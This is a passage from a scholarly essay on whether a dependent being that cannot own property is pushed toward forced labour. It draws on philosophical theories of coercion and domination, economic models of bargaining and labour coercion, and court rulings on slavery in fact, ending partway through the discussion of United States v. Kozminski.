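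The being can refuse to sweep, since a worker's power to withhold labour doesn't come from the law. But it has no stored food, so it will be hungry by evening, and the farmer can wait much longer for a clean yard. Hale's reasoning implies that, unless somebody else wants its work, the being will get only enough food to keep it working, as a horse would, plus whatever the farmer adds out of kindness.

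The American economist Henry George had gone further in *Progress and Poverty* (1879). In the chapter *The Enslavement of Laborers the Ultimate Result of Private Property in Land*, he imagines a hundred men on an island from which none can escape. George says it makes no difference whether one of them owns the other ninety-nine or owns all the soil. Either way, he has the power of life and death over them, since as landowner he could force them into the sea by refusing to let them live on the island. Most countries have many landowners, but George expected the same result there. Once people could no longer move to cheaper land, competition among labourers would push their wages down to a bare living. He described serfdom as a way of artificially creating the island's conditions, by forbidding peasants to leave the estate.

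George's argument is hard to fault when applied to the island, but it has mostly failed as a prediction about market societies. Real wages in industrial countries have risen many times over since 1879, even though nearly all the land has an owner. George allowed for this in principle when he wrote that owning land gives power over people only to the degree that they need to use it.

### Competition among owners

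The usual reply to both Hale and George is that owners compete. If ten men share the island and each wants workers, a labourer who dislikes one owner's terms can walk to the next farm. No single owner can then starve him into submission, and each has to offer roughly what the others offer. The ten could agree to keep wages down, but any one of them would gain by breaking the agreement when he was short of workers.

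Competition protects the labourer from any particular owner, but he must still work for some owner, which is what troubled Widerquist about the Big Casino. The encyclopedia entry *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that theories that look for a particular coercer will find little coercion in a market with many employers. A theory that looks at the whole structure may find more, because owners together control access to land and materials, whether or not any of them means to coerce. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality*, Cohen describes this as a gap between rights and powers. Everyone in a capitalist society has the right not to work for anyone, but only some people have the power to live without working for an employer.

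A being that cannot own property benefits less from competition between employers than a wage worker does. If it works for a farmer, a neighbour can't attract it with higher pay, because it couldn't keep the money. He can offer better meals, a warmer room or shorter hours, which it can enjoy without owning them. But it couldn't take him to court if he broke his promise, and it has no savings to live on while it looks for someone else to support it. Moving for better terms is therefore risky, and a farmer who knows this can offer a little less than his neighbours with little risk of losing it.

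### Leaving one by one

Some wage workers escape employers altogether. In *The Structure of Proletarian Unfreedom* (1983), Cohen pointed to immigrants who arrived in Britain with almost nothing and opened their own shops after years of long hours and saving. He thought this raised a serious difficulty for Marx's claim that workers are forced to sell their labour power. It is hard to claim that someone is forced to stay in the working class if she could leave it but doesn't try.

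Cohen answered with an example of ten people in a locked room. Anyone who picks up the key on the floor can open the door and leave, but only one person can get out. Nobody tries. Each of the ten is free to leave, since nobody would get in the way, but only on condition that the others stay. Cohen calls this collective unfreedom, which a group suffers when its members can't all do something, even if any one of them could. He argued that workers are in a similar position, because the economy has room for some more small shopkeepers, but not for the whole working class to become shopkeepers.

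The philosopher George Brenkert denied that workers are free, even as individuals, to leave the working class. Cohen (1985), in *Are workers forced to sell their labor power?*, defended the claim that they are, on the ground that there are more routes out than workers trying to take them. Whether he was right about Britain in the 1980s depends partly on how much hardship a route can involve and still count as a way out. A worker with three children and no savings might reasonably say that the routes open to her were too hard to count.

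A being that cannot own property can't leave as Cohen's shopkeepers did, by saving, because it has no wage to save. So the argument that Cohen's workers are not individually unfree doesn't apply to it, however talented or frugal it is. In Cohen's room, any one of the ten people can leave, but they can't all leave. Among beings that cannot own property, no one can leave while the law stands, but a single change in the law would let all of them start saving.

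### Dependence on a kind master

Suppose the farmer never mentions work. He likes the being, feeds it well and expects nothing. He hasn't made a proposal, so he hasn't made a threat under any of the theories of coercion.

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit would still deny that the being is free. *Republicanism* (1997) revived the idea, which he traced to ancient Rome, that a slave with a gentle master remains a slave. On his view, being free means living without domination. *Just Freedom* (2014) illustrates this with Nora, the heroine of Henrik Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald adores her and lets her do almost anything she likes. But nineteenth-century law gives him the power to stop her, so she can do as she likes only as long as he is willing to let her.

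Nozick made a related point about kindness in *The Tale of the Slave*, although he was not a republican. The story starts with a brutal master who gradually becomes kinder. He begins to beat the slave only for breaking stated rules, then shares things out according to need, then requires only three days' work a week. Nozick continues until the slave is one voter among thousands and asks at which stage the slavery ended. His target was the democratic state, but the early stages support Pettit, because few readers will say that the slave became free when the master became kinder.

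Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the rival view that freedom is the absence of interference, reply that we can account for kind masters without a special idea of domination. On their view, a being's freedom depends on how likely others are to interfere, and with which choices. A being whose farmer would almost certainly never evict it is nearly as free as one whose farmer couldn't. Pettit finds this hard to accept because it implies that a slave could make himself freer by flattering his master.

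His mention of flattery matters for the second step. A being that could lose its supper has good reason to make itself useful. It may sweep the yard before anyone asks, laugh at the farmer's jokes and never mention that its back hurts. It does work it does not want to do because it is dependent, even though the farmer makes no threat and may sincerely believe that it likes to help. Nobody exacts this work, so it is not forced labour as defined here, and an observer who counted only threats would miss it.

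Pettit has written that in a labour market with enough good jobs, no worker would be at the mercy of a particular master, because she could move on if he interfered with her. The objection from competition therefore succeeds against the claim that wage workers are always dominated, provided that they can afford to change jobs, which a being without savings usually can't.

Immanuel Kant argued that people who depend on others for their living should not vote. *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) divides citizens into active ones, who may vote, and passive ones, who may not. An active citizen must owe his living to his own rights and powers, not to another person's choice. Apprentices, domestic servants and the woodcutter who works in someone's yard are passive. The travelling blacksmith in India who takes his hammer and anvil into people's houses is also passive, but the European blacksmith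 who sells finished goods is active. In *Theory and Practice* (1793), Kant said that an independent man may serve others only by selling what is his, not by letting them use his powers. He admitted that it was difficult to say exactly what makes a man his own master. He also counted all women as passive, whatever they owned, so property was not his only criterion.

Kant's blacksmiths show why independence in his sense requires the capacity to own. The European can sell a horseshoe because it belongs to him until the customer pays. A being that owns nothing it makes can never sell a product, so it can only put its powers at someone's disposal. Kant thought passive citizenship was compatible with a person's freedom and equality as a human being, partly because the laws had to let anyone work his way up to active status, which this being can't do. Kant also didn't think servants' work was forced,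 so the most we can take from him is that the being lacks independence, and he would have denied it a vote for that reason. A modern reader may prefer to conclude that everyone needs enough security to vote without fear of a master.

### When the being says yes

All these theories leave open what follows if the being gladly accepts the farmer's terms for life. Nozick was willing to enforce such a bargain. According to the encyclopedia article *Robert Nozick*, his most controversial claim was that a free system would let adults sell themselves into slavery if nobody coerced them.

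David Ellerman, an American economist and philosopher, argues in *Inalienable Rights* (2010) and other works that a contract giving one person the legal position of another's tool is invalid even if that person consents. A man who lends out his van and goes home is innocent if the borrower uses it in a burglary. But if he hires himself out as a driver and knowingly drives the burglars to the house, he is guilty along with them, whatever his contract says about obeying orders. Ellerman concludes that people can't transfer responsibility for their actions even if they want to, so the transfer described in such a contract never takes place.

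Kant had reached a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He held that a person who gave up all freedom by contract would stop being a person, and so would have no duty to keep the contract.

Ellerman applies the argument well beyond slavery, to coverture and even to ordinary employment, which makes it easier to challenge. An employee agrees to follow certain instructions for certain hours, and the law still holds her responsible for any crimes she commits at work, so it is not obvious that her contract treats her as a thing. Ellerman answers that the law gives the employer everything she helps to produce, as though she were one of the machines. Most legal systems do not treat this as a contradiction, since people may sell their share in advance.

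The being resembles a machine more closely than the employee does, because it receives no wage for what it makes. It may also be unable to contract at all, in which case the law has assigned its labour to someone else without its consent. Ellerman often quotes the abolitionists' complaint that American law treated a slave as a chattel except when punishing him. The same complaint would apply if the law punished our being for stealing the farmer's bread but did not allow it to own bread. But Ellerman's argument depends on responsible agency, so it does not cover an animal, or any other being that can suffer and work but can't be held responsible for what it does.

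### The bargain at the gate

If the farmer already owes the being its food, the accounts of Nozick, Wertheimer and Olsaretti all lead to the same result. The farmer is threatening to withhold food the being has a right to. If the being works to avoid starving, it doesn't work voluntarily, so its work meets both parts of the definition of forced labour.

A hungry being arrives at the gate of a farmer who owes it nothing, and he will feed it only if it sweeps for him. Philosophers disagree about whether that work is forced. For Nozick and Wertheimer, the farmer is making an offer. Zimmerman would first want to know whether the farmer helped to close off the being's alternatives. Olsaretti would deny that the being accepts voluntarily, but forced labour also requires the threat of a penalty, and only someone who follows Hale will say that an owner imposes a penalty by declining to give away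 his own food. Pettit can say that the being has come under the farmer's power, and Ellerman can say that no promise it makes could turn it into the farmer's instrument, but neither has to call the first day's sweeping forced.

However, an arrangement that begins as an offer can later give the farmer something to threaten with, because the being has come to live on it. Say the farmer asks for two hours' sweeping a day, and after a year he demands eight. The being's normal day now includes food in return for two hours' work, so the new demand is a threat by Nozick's 1969 test. The farmer can't answer, as a shopkeeper could, that the customer is free to buy elsewhere. This is the best philosophical support for the second step. It shows how a supporter who never intended to coerce anyone could end up able to do so, but not how often supporters make such demands.

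## Economic models of dependence and forced labour

Supporters are more likely to make such demands if they profit from them. Economists have worked out when employers profit from squeezing or coercing workers who have little to fall back on. A small bargaining example shows much of their reasoning.

### Splitting a hundred

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman's work on a farm yields 100 a period, and her upkeep costs 40. If she and the farmer can't agree, he gets nothing and she gets her outside option, d. An agreement therefore gives the two of them 100 − d more than a quarrel would. If they split this gain equally, she receives

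d + (100 − d)/2 = (100 + d)/2.

If she has nothing to fall back on, d is 0 and she gets 50. That leaves her 10 after upkeep, so in four periods she can save enough to refuse work for one period and look for a better job. If the law guarantees her upkeep whenever she is out of work, d is 40 and she gets 70, which leaves her 30 to save. The guarantee raises her pay by 20 even though she never draws on it.

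The farmer can promise the same sums to a being that cannot own anything, but it has no secure claim to them. Even if he keeps his word and spends all 50 on it, it can't save the extra 10, so after a hundred periods it is no better able to refuse him than at the start. Only an enforceable guarantee of upkeep would raise its d.

The formula may exaggerate what the guarantee does for pay. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, criticised treating an outside option as the point from which the two sides divide the gain. They predicted that an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would actually leave to take it, and this prediction did well in their experiment. *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* describes the outcome as close to an ordinary split in which neither side may get less than its outside option. By that rule, a guarantee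 of 40 does nothing for a woman who already gets 50, since she wouldn't leave for less, but a guarantee of 60 would raise her pay to 60.

The figure of 70 is still right if she can draw her upkeep while she haggles with the farmer, because a long dispute then hurts her less. Delay hurts a being more if it can't eat until it agrees, and it may settle for much less than half.

### A second farmer

Suppose a neighbour also wants the woman's work. Abreu and Manea, in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers, one who values the goods at h and another who values them at a lower figure, l. If everyone is patient, the outside option principle predicts a price of h/2 or l, whichever is larger. If her work is worth 100 to the farmer and 40 to the neighbour, she still gets 50, but if it is worth 80 to the neighbour, she gets 80.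 They find that other prices are possible, but none below h/2.

So a rival helps her only if he values her work at more than she would get without him, he is willing to bid against the farmer, and she is free to leave. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang found that migrants already in the United Arab Emirates earned more once they could change employers without the first employer's permission. Blattman quotes their paper in *What happens when you release people from bonded labor in the Emirates*.

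For a being that cannot own property, the effect of competition between employers depends on who gets the wage. If the wage always goes to the same supporter, a higher bid enriches him and may not improve the being's life at all. If each employer keeps what the being produces, rivals can still bid for it by offering comforts, but it uses these up as it receives them. If all the employers lose interest in the winter, it will go hungry just as soon as if nobody had ever bid for it.

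### Free land and bound peasants

In *The Causes of Slavery*, the economist Evsey Domar (1969) proposed an explanation for why landowners would want to take away a worker's freedom to leave. The paper appeared in a journal the next year as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. Domar's main example was Russia, where peasants were free before 1550 and had become serfs a hundred years later.

Domar starts with a country where good land is plentiful and a family needs only its own labour to farm it. Each worker produces the same amount however many others there are. If a family can grow 100 units per worker on its own plot, nobody will work for a landlord for less than 100, and a landlord who pays that much has nothing left. The country fills up with family farms, as much of the American North did. A government could still tax the farmers to support an idle class, but that class couldn't live on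 rent.

Suppose the government now gives a small class the sole right to own land. The peasants, now without property, have to work for these landowners. Yet Domar argues that the landowners gain little as long as the peasants are free to move. Landowners who are short of workers bid up the wage until it is about what one more worker adds to the harvest, which is still close to 100 while land is plentiful.

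The bidding stops only when the government also takes away the peasants' right to move. Each landlord can then keep whatever his peasants grow beyond their subsistence, which would be 60 a head if they grew 100 and needed 40. Domar concludes that a country can have any two of free land, peasants who may move, and a landowning class that doesn't work, but not all three. "Free" land here means plentiful land, whether or not somebody has title to it.

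Domar's model counts against the second step of the argument, the claim that dependence tends to become forced labour. In the model, landless peasants depend on landowners for their living, but they do well until a law stops them from leaving.

In Russia, the government restricted peasants' movement by law under pressure from landowners who were short of labour. Moscow fought long wars and supported its soldiers by giving them estates, while peasants were leaving central Russia for better soil in newly conquered lands along the Volga. The greatest magnates favoured free movement because they could attract peasants with privileges and protection, but smaller landholders kept losing workers and wanted it stopped. Domar notes that Russian novels written long afterwards still described a landowner's standing more by the number of "souls" he owned than by his acres.

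Domar also asked when an owner would give up his slaves. A free worker may produce more than a slave because he is better motivated, but he also costs more. The owner will therefore keep his slaves unless

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws,

where Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf is the free worker's wage, and Ws is the cost of keeping the slave. Say that a free worker produces 20 more than a slave. If his wage is 90 and a slave's upkeep is 40, he costs 50 more, so the owner keeps the slave. If a growing population has pushed the wage down to 45, he costs only 5 more, and the owner is better off hiring him. In that situation, Domar writes, slaves "become free provided they stay poor". (Workers whom an employer could copy might reach it much sooner.) Forced labour is most tempting where free workers would earn far more than their keep.

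The weak point of the theory, as Domar admitted, is that it does not explain the government's behaviour. Without compulsion, plentiful land produces free farmers, and serfdom can outlast plentiful land or begin without it. The Black Death killed so many English workers that landlords had strong reason to bind the survivors, but serfdom did not return. Domar wondered whether landlords had switched to sheep, which need few workers. However, English wool exports fell by 27 per cent between 1350 and 1400, so he fell back on a political explanation. Landlords who had lost the most peasants would have wanted other landlords' peasants to be free to move, so landlords were unlikely to act together.

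Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism* later formalized Domar's hypothesis in a model where it also matters who holds land rights at the start. According to the University of Warwick magazine *Advantage* (2018), the idea set off a long debate, and scholars largely dismissed it.

A being that cannot own anything couldn't escape by farming empty land, as Domar's free farmers can. It could farm only as a squatter, and anyone could legally take its crop. The right to change employers wouldn't help it much either if the law gave its wages to a fixed supporter. If an employer paid 90 for its work and the supporter spent 40 on its upkeep, the supporter would keep 50. That is much what a Russian serf owner collected, and the supporter would collect it even if the being changed employers every week. The wage rule would therefore have much the same effect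 on this being as the ban on moving had on Russian serfs.

### Coercion and the worker's alternatives

Some historians have argued that scarce labour helped to free Europe's serfs, because the survivors of the Black Death could find better lives elsewhere. But Domar's reasoning suggests that scarce labour gives landlords more reason to bind their workers. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models both effects.

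A producer meets a worker who has no wealth. He chooses an amount of "guns", g, which stands for anything that makes refusal more painful, such as armed guards, confiscated documents or a court that favours him. He also offers her a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. If she refuses and runs, her payoff is ū − g, her outside option minus the harm the guns do her. If she accepts, she chooses her effort, a, between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that the work succeeds.

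The contract has to be worth at least ū − g to her, or she will run. One more unit of guns therefore lets the producer cut the wage for success by one unit. He pays that wage only when the work succeeds, so on average he saves a. He keeps adding guns until the next unit would cost more than that, which happens when

χ′(g) = a/η.

The cost of the guns is η times χ(g), and χ′(g) is the rate at which χ rises as the producer adds guns. η is high where the law or public opinion makes coercion expensive. If, for illustration, χ(g) is half of g squared and η is 0.05, a worker who succeeds half the time faces 10 units of guns, and one who succeeds four times in five faces 16. Effort and coercion rise together because the more often a producer has to pay for success, the more he gains from a lower wage.

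By the same logic, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that a producer uses more guns against a worker with poor alternatives, even though she has nowhere else to go. Because she will accept worse terms, it is profitable to get more effort out of her. With more effort she succeeds more often and is paid wages more often, so the producer gains more from using force to cut them. Her welfare is ū − g, her outside option minus the producer's guns, so she is hurt by both the poorer alternatives and the added coercion. If her outside option falls from 40 to 30 and the producer raises his guns from 10 to 12, her welfare drops from 30 to 18.

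Coercion may also have a fixed cost, such as the risk of breaking the law, which will deter some producers. A producer is more likely to incur this cost when the worker's outside option is worse. This is the closest any of these models comes to Schwitzgebel's "tend to", because greater dependence makes forced labour more profitable but a high enough cost of coercion can still prevent it.

Other coercive employers make things worse, because a runaway may fall into their hands. Acemoglu and Wolitzky write the outside option as

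ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]G,

where ũ is the wage in the free sector, G is the average level of coercion, and γ is the chance that a runaway meets another coercive producer. Suppose ũ is 40 and G is 4. If half of all runaways meet another coercive producer, ū is 36. If nine in ten do, it is 4.

When workers become scarce, output falls and its price rises, which makes coercion more profitable, but wages in the free sector also rise, which improves workers' outside option and makes coercion less profitable. Coercion increases if scarcity adds more to the value of a worker's output than to her outside option. For example, if the value of her output rises from 100 to 110 and her outside option rises from 40 to 45, the gap widens from 60 to 65 and producers will use more coercion. If her outside option rose to 60 instead, the gap would shrink to 50.

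Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that serfdom faded in western Europe because serfs could run away to towns, while landlords in the east tightened it because towns there were few and weak and westerners were paying well for eastern farm produce. Their model also allows for producers having to invest in guns before they know whether they will have any workers. A shortage of workers then makes the investment riskier, and this effect always works against coercion.

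Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that producers have already captured, tricked or inherited their workers, so they don't compete to attract them. They also assume that the producer has land or equipment that makes the worker's effort worth much more than her alternatives. Both assumptions would fit a productive being with a single supporter. The model predicts more coercion when workers have worse alternatives and when they are easier to coerce. Such a being would have poor alternatives because it couldn't keep a wage from the free sector, and it would be easy to coerce if no court heard its complaints.

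It also predicts that learning a skill she could use elsewhere protects a worker from coercion by improving her outside option, while learning a skill useful only to her present master makes her worse off, because he coerces her harder. A being that can't keep wages anywhere has less to gain from skills it could use elsewhere, and would benefit from hiding any talent useful only to its present master.

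The case of Domar's poor free workers, whose employers have no use for compulsion, does not contradict this, because the extra workers there lower both wages and the value of what each worker adds. The being's outside option, by contrast, is low because of a legal rule, so its work may still be worth 100. A supporter who already provides only bare upkeep has no wage left to cut, a limit that Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model does not include, but he can still use threats to make the being work harder.

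### Choosing bondage

Many people have entered servitude by agreement. A bonded labourer, for example, takes an advance from a landlord and has to work for him in return. *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* (Genicot, 2001) showed how a ban on bonded labour can help even poor workers who would choose it, because the availability of bonded labour may have removed a better option. This contradicts critics who argue that a ban can only hurt these workers, since bonded labour must be their best option if they choose it.

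The villagers in her model own nothing and can't store anything. They earn nothing in the lean season and a wage, w, at harvest, so they need credit to eat in between. A bank will lend to them, but they have no collateral, and all it can do to a borrower who defaults is refuse to lend to her again. She repays only if

U(w − repayment) + δV(loans) ≥ U(w) + δV(no loans).

U is her satisfaction from what she consumes at harvest, V is the value of her later life with or without loans, and δ is how much the future matters to her. The left side describes repaying and staying on good terms with the bank, while the right side describes keeping the whole wage and never borrowing again.

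Unlike the bank, the landlord doesn't have to trust anyone to repay, because he feeds his workers the same amount, S, in both seasons and keeps the harvest. Once he offers these terms to everybody, a borrower can default on the bank, keep her entire harvest wage, and bond herself when she next runs out of food. If bondage is better than life without loans, its value replaces V(no loans) on the right side. Default becomes more attractive, and the bank lends less. The landlord sets S just high enough that no loan is safe. The bank then refuses everyone, and the villagers choose bondage because it is better than a lean season without food.

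In Genicot's numerical example, the harvest wage is 2, the bank's cost of capital is 11 per cent, and δ is 0.9. Bonded labourers consume 0.88 in each season. If the government bans bondage, a villager can borrow about 0.95 in the lean season, repay 1.05 at harvest and have about 0.95 left. The ban raises her consumption in both seasons, although she would have freely chosen bondage if it were legal. A new lender without a ban might achieve very little, because the landlord could slightly improve his terms and make the new loans unsafe too.

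The result has exceptions. A ban brings no gain if harvest wages are so low that no bank would lend anyway. The model also assumes that the landlord can commit to taking in defaulters on the advertised terms. If he can't, he will offer them only the bare minimum, borrowers will be afraid to default, and the bank will lend. Bondage then does the villagers no harm and may help them. But if he can afford to bribe borrowers to default at harvest, the bank will again refuse to lend, so he never has to pay the bribe.

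Like the villagers whom no bank would serve, a being that cannot own property cannot get bank credit. It has no harvest wage from which to repay a loan, and the borrowed money wouldn't be its own. So a ban on bonded labour would not bring it credit unless the law also let it keep a wage. Someone else might even agree to its bondage. *Child Bonded Labor* points out that a debtor may pledge his child instead of himself, and a supporter who controls a being's labour could pledge the being in the same way.

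### Supporters who care

None of these models includes a supporter who cares about the worker, though parents, spouses and many employers do care about the people they support. Domar's landlords might demand less than they could because of custom or because their serfs could run away, while Acemoglu and Wolitzky's producer and Genicot's landlord care only about profit.

To add affection to Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, suppose the producer gives each unit of the worker's welfare a weight of α relative to a unit of his own profit. Another unit of guns still saves him an average of a, but it also lowers her welfare by one unit, which he now counts as a loss of α. His rule becomes χ′(g) = (a − α)/η, and he uses no guns if α is at least as large as a. With the invented figures used earlier and a worker who succeeds half the time, a producer who doesn't care about her uses 10 units of guns. If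 her effort stays the same, a producer with an α of 1/4 uses 5 units, and one with an α of 1/2 uses none. Mild affection therefore reduces coercion without ending it, but stronger affection can end it even if the producer still values her welfare less than his own profit.

Affection also weakens the farmer's bargaining position. A farmer who couldn't bear to see the being starve can't convincingly threaten to stop feeding it. If the being knows this, it in effect has an outside option of 40 and can refuse to sweep the yard.

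That protection lasts only while the supporter stays the same. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when producers can sell coerced workers to one another, the workers end up with the most productive producers, who coerce them the most. A kind farmer might refuse to sell his workers, but his creditors or heirs could still sell them.

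## Treaties and court rulings on slavery in fact

No country's law now lets one person own another, so modern courts have to identify slavery by how one person treated another. Judges have had to decide how much control amounts to ownership in practice, and whether work done out of hunger can count as forced. Their rulings suggest how courts would treat a farmer who tells a dependent being to work or leave.

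### What the treaties define

The League of Nations' *Slavery Convention* (1926), the source of the usual definition of slavery, covers any "status or condition" in which somebody exercises an owner's powers over a person. Governments also promised in Article 5 to keep forced labour "from developing into conditions analogous to slavery", so they evidently believed that it could. That is close to the end of the process Schwitzgebel described, but the governments took no position on whether dependence leads to forced labour.

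In 1956 the United Nations added a Supplementary Convention on practices similar to slavery, including debt bondage and serfdom. Debt bondage is a debtor's pledge of his own work or a dependant's when the creditor doesn't count the work's fair value towards the debt, or when the length and nature of the work aren't fixed. A serf is a tenant who must by law, custom or agreement live and work on someone else's land, with or without pay, and who can't change his status.

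The International Labour Organization's *Forced Labour Convention* (1930) defines forced labour as involuntary work under threat of a penalty. It exempts military service, ordinary civic duties, supervised convict labour, emergencies and small communal tasks. Governments could phase out other forced labour gradually, but in most cases they had to pay the workers in cash, and the wages had to go to each worker individually, not to a chief "or to any other authority". The drafters thus saw a wage of one's own as a protection even for people whom the state was already compelling to work, and a being that cannot own anything could not have had that protection.

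In a survey by its committee of legal experts, the ILO (2007) explained that the penalty that makes work forced need not be criminal. Losing a right or privilege, such as housing or promotion, can be enough. The need to earn a living makes work forced only in combination with something for which the employer or the state is responsible.

The dependent being can therefore argue that, although nobody is to blame for its need to eat, the state is answerable for a law that stops it from keeping a wage. A non-binding ILO recommendation of 1930 lends some support to this argument. It urged governments not to push people into work indirectly, for example through very heavy taxes or restrictions on possessing, occupying or using land.

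### The women in the Melbourne brothel

The High Court of Australia's *The Queen v Tang* (2008) concerned five Thai women who had come to Australia voluntarily to work as prostitutes. Wei Tang, who owned a licensed brothel in Melbourne, had a share in syndicates that bought four of them from recruiters for $20,000 each. Each woman then owed about $45,000. Customers paid $110, of which $50 came off the woman's debt, so she had to serve about 900 customers to clear it. Working six days a week, this took her four to six months. If she worked on the seventh day, she could keep the $50 per customer.

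Tang kept the women's passports and return tickets. She housed them, fed them well and saw to their medical care, and nobody locked them in. But they rarely left their lodgings, because they worked long hours, had been told not to go out alone and were afraid of immigration officers. Two of them eventually paid off their debts, got their passports back and could then choose their working hours and where they lived.

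The court restored Tang's convictions for possessing and using slaves. Chief Justice Gleeson reasoned that many countries that signed the 1926 treaty, including Australia, had already abolished legal slavery, so the word "condition" must have been included to cover slavery in fact. He used a list of owners' powers that the UN Secretary-General had drawn up in 1953. The list includes buying a person, using her labour with almost no restriction, and taking what the labour produces without paying what it is worth. The jury could find all three powers in this case. The women's consent did not rule out slavery, because some societies that allowed slavery had let people sell themselves into it.

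Gleeson also warned against calling every bad job slavery. Employers normally have some control over where employees go, and harsh, exploitative conditions do not by themselves amount to slavery. The control must be of the kind and degree that an owner would have if the law allowed people to be owned.

Tang's case shows that a supporter can provide food, a room and a doctor and still be a slaveholder. The two women who cleared their debts went free, so being able to keep earnings, or at least have them counted, can provide a way out. A being whose earnings belonged to somebody else could clear a debt only if that person chose to put the earnings towards it.

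### Control like an owner's

The Australian judges left the necessary degree of control rather vague. The Research Network on the Legal Parameters of Slavery, a group of lawyers, historians and other scholars, tried to make it more precise in *The Bellagio–Harvard Guidelines on the Legal Parameters of Slavery* (2012). They look first for possession, which means that a slaveholder controls a person much as he might control a thing, and so deprives her of liberty for a period whose end she can't foresee. He can do this without locks or violence, for instance by holding her identity documents or keeping her away from the police and the courts.

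If one person has control over another "tantamount to possession", then buying her, lending her out for profit, leaving her to an heir or working her to exhaustion is an act of slavery. Even forced labour is not slavery without that control. An employer does not possess staff by making legitimate decisions about managing them.

The guidelines do not bind any court, and they are arguably stricter than the treaty, which refers to "any or all" of an owner's powers. The difference matters for a being that cannot own property. Whoever uses its work also takes what it produces and need not pay it anything it can keep, so one of the powers on the UN's list is present from the start. If that power alone were enough, almost any unpaid job would make such a being a slave. Under the guidelines, a court would still have to find that somebody possessed the being.

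### The girl who went back

Siwa-Akofa Siliadin arrived in Paris from Togo in 1994, aged fifteen. The woman who brought her had agreed to send her to school and regularise her immigration status, and Siliadin was to do housework until she had repaid her air fare. Instead, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Siliadin v. France* (2005), the woman took her passport and "lent" her to a couple, who decided to keep her. Siliadin cleaned, cooked and looked after their children for about fifteen hours a day, seven days a week. She slept on a mattress on the floor of the baby's room, and the couple never paid her.

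In December 1995 she escaped to another household, where she received 2,500 francs a month, decent accommodation and food. After about six months an uncle told her to go back to the couple, and she obeyed. She stayed until the police raided their home in 1998.

French judges disagreed about whether Siliadin had been dependent on the couple she worked for. A Paris court convicted the couple of taking advantage of a vulnerable person to obtain unpaid services. An appeal court acquitted them because Siliadin had taken the children to their activities, telephoned her uncle, and left for months before returning without coercion. After a further appeal, a court in Versailles held that she had been dependent even though she had once left. She was a minor with no passport, usually no money and no right to be in France, and the judges attributed her return to resignation and family pressure.

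The European judges could call the work forced only if Siliadin had done it under threat of a penalty. Nobody had threatened her directly, but she was afraid of arrest, and the couple encouraged that fear. The judges considered this as serious as a direct threat, especially for a minor, and concluded that she had at least done forced labour.

The judges also found servitude, a more serious condition in which someone is coerced into providing services, has to live on another person's property and can't change her situation. They reached this finding partly because Siliadin had "no means of subsistence" outside the couple's home. They ruled that France had violated the European Convention on Human Rights because its criminal law did not protect her effectively.

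But the European judges held that she was not a slave, because the couple had no "genuine right of legal ownership" over her. The High Court of Australia later pointed out that nobody in France could have had such a right. It also noted that the judges had not addressed the treaty's words "condition" and "any or all". The criticism seems right, since a test that requires legal ownership can't identify slavery in any country that has abolished it.

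### "Return to work or leave"

Strawberry pickers in Greece received almost the same ultimatum as the being at the farm. Around 150 Bangladeshi men without work permits picked fruit near Manolada in 2012 and 2013, some for six months. Their employers had promised them €22 a day. According to the Council of Europe's *Chowdury and Others v. Greece*, they worked from seven in the morning until seven at night under armed guards and were paid nothing. The Open Society Justice Initiative, a group of human rights lawyers, says that when the men went on strike, the employer told them to return to work or leave the farm. They feared losing their back pay and their only means of support, and being detained as illegal migrants. When a crowd of workers later demanded their wages, guards shot and wounded many of them.

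A Greek court acquitted employers of trafficking their seasonal pickers, partly because the men had been free to leave. In *Chowdury and Others v. Greece* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights disagreed. It held that a worker who initially agreed to a job is no longer working voluntarily if the employer abuses his power or exploits the worker's vulnerability. Unpaid wages helped to keep the men there, because the longer they stayed, the more they would lose by leaving. The European Court found forced labour but not servitude, since the men knew the work was seasonal and had no reason to think their condition was permanent.

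A being that cannot own anything has no back pay to lose, so an employer can't use unpaid wages to keep it from leaving. But its situation is more likely to be permanent, because it will last until the law changes.

The Greek case is a poor test of dependence alone because it also involved armed guards and fear of deportation. In February 2025, the European Court of Human Rights decided a case with neither, *I.C. v. the Republic of Moldova*. A woman with an intellectual disability had moved from a state institution to a couple's farm, where she worked without wages while the couple housed and fed her. She said she was also sexually abused there. The court found that Moldova had failed to protect her, and that it had breached the ban on slavery and forced labour and violated other rights. The case suggests that a court can take an exploited dependant's claim seriously without finding that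 she was confined or threatened with deportation.

### Hunger as force in India

In all of these cases, someone did more than benefit from a worker's poverty. The Supreme Court of India came much closer to treating poverty itself as force in *People's Union for Democratic Rights v Union of India* (1982). Labourers working for contractors on Asian Games venues in Delhi received 8.25 rupees a day, below the minimum wage of 9.25, because recruiters kept one rupee as commission.

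India's constitution forbids *begar*, meaning compulsory unpaid work, and "other similar forms of forced labour". Justice Bhagwati reasoned that nobody would willingly work for less than the law entitled him to, so a person who did was presumably acting under compulsion, which could come from hunger or destitution as well as from a beating. He concluded that force includes economic circumstances that leave a needy person no alternative, and that work for less than the minimum wage was therefore forced labour.

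The ruling is narrower than its language about hunger suggests. Bhagwati said that a labourer who receives the minimum wage is not a forced labourer, because he gets what the law entitles him to. Yet a man earning 9.25 rupees may be just as hungry as a man earning 8.25, and just as unable to refuse the work. Hunger explains why the underpaid man accepts the job, but a court decides whether his labour is forced by comparing his pay with the legal minimum. The ruling thus resembles the philosophical accounts that measure a proposal against what the recipient has a right to.

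### The American change of course

The United States Supreme Court set a much narrower standard in *United States v. Kozminski* (1988). Two men with intellectual disabilities had worked on a Michigan dairy farm seven days a week, often for seventeen hours a day. At first they received $15 a week, and later nothing. The owners told them not to leave, brought them back when they did, and discouraged them from contacting their relatives. Prosecutors charged the owners with holding the men in involuntary servitude, and the trial judge told the jury that any means of compulsion could count if it left the victims believing they had no choice but to stay.

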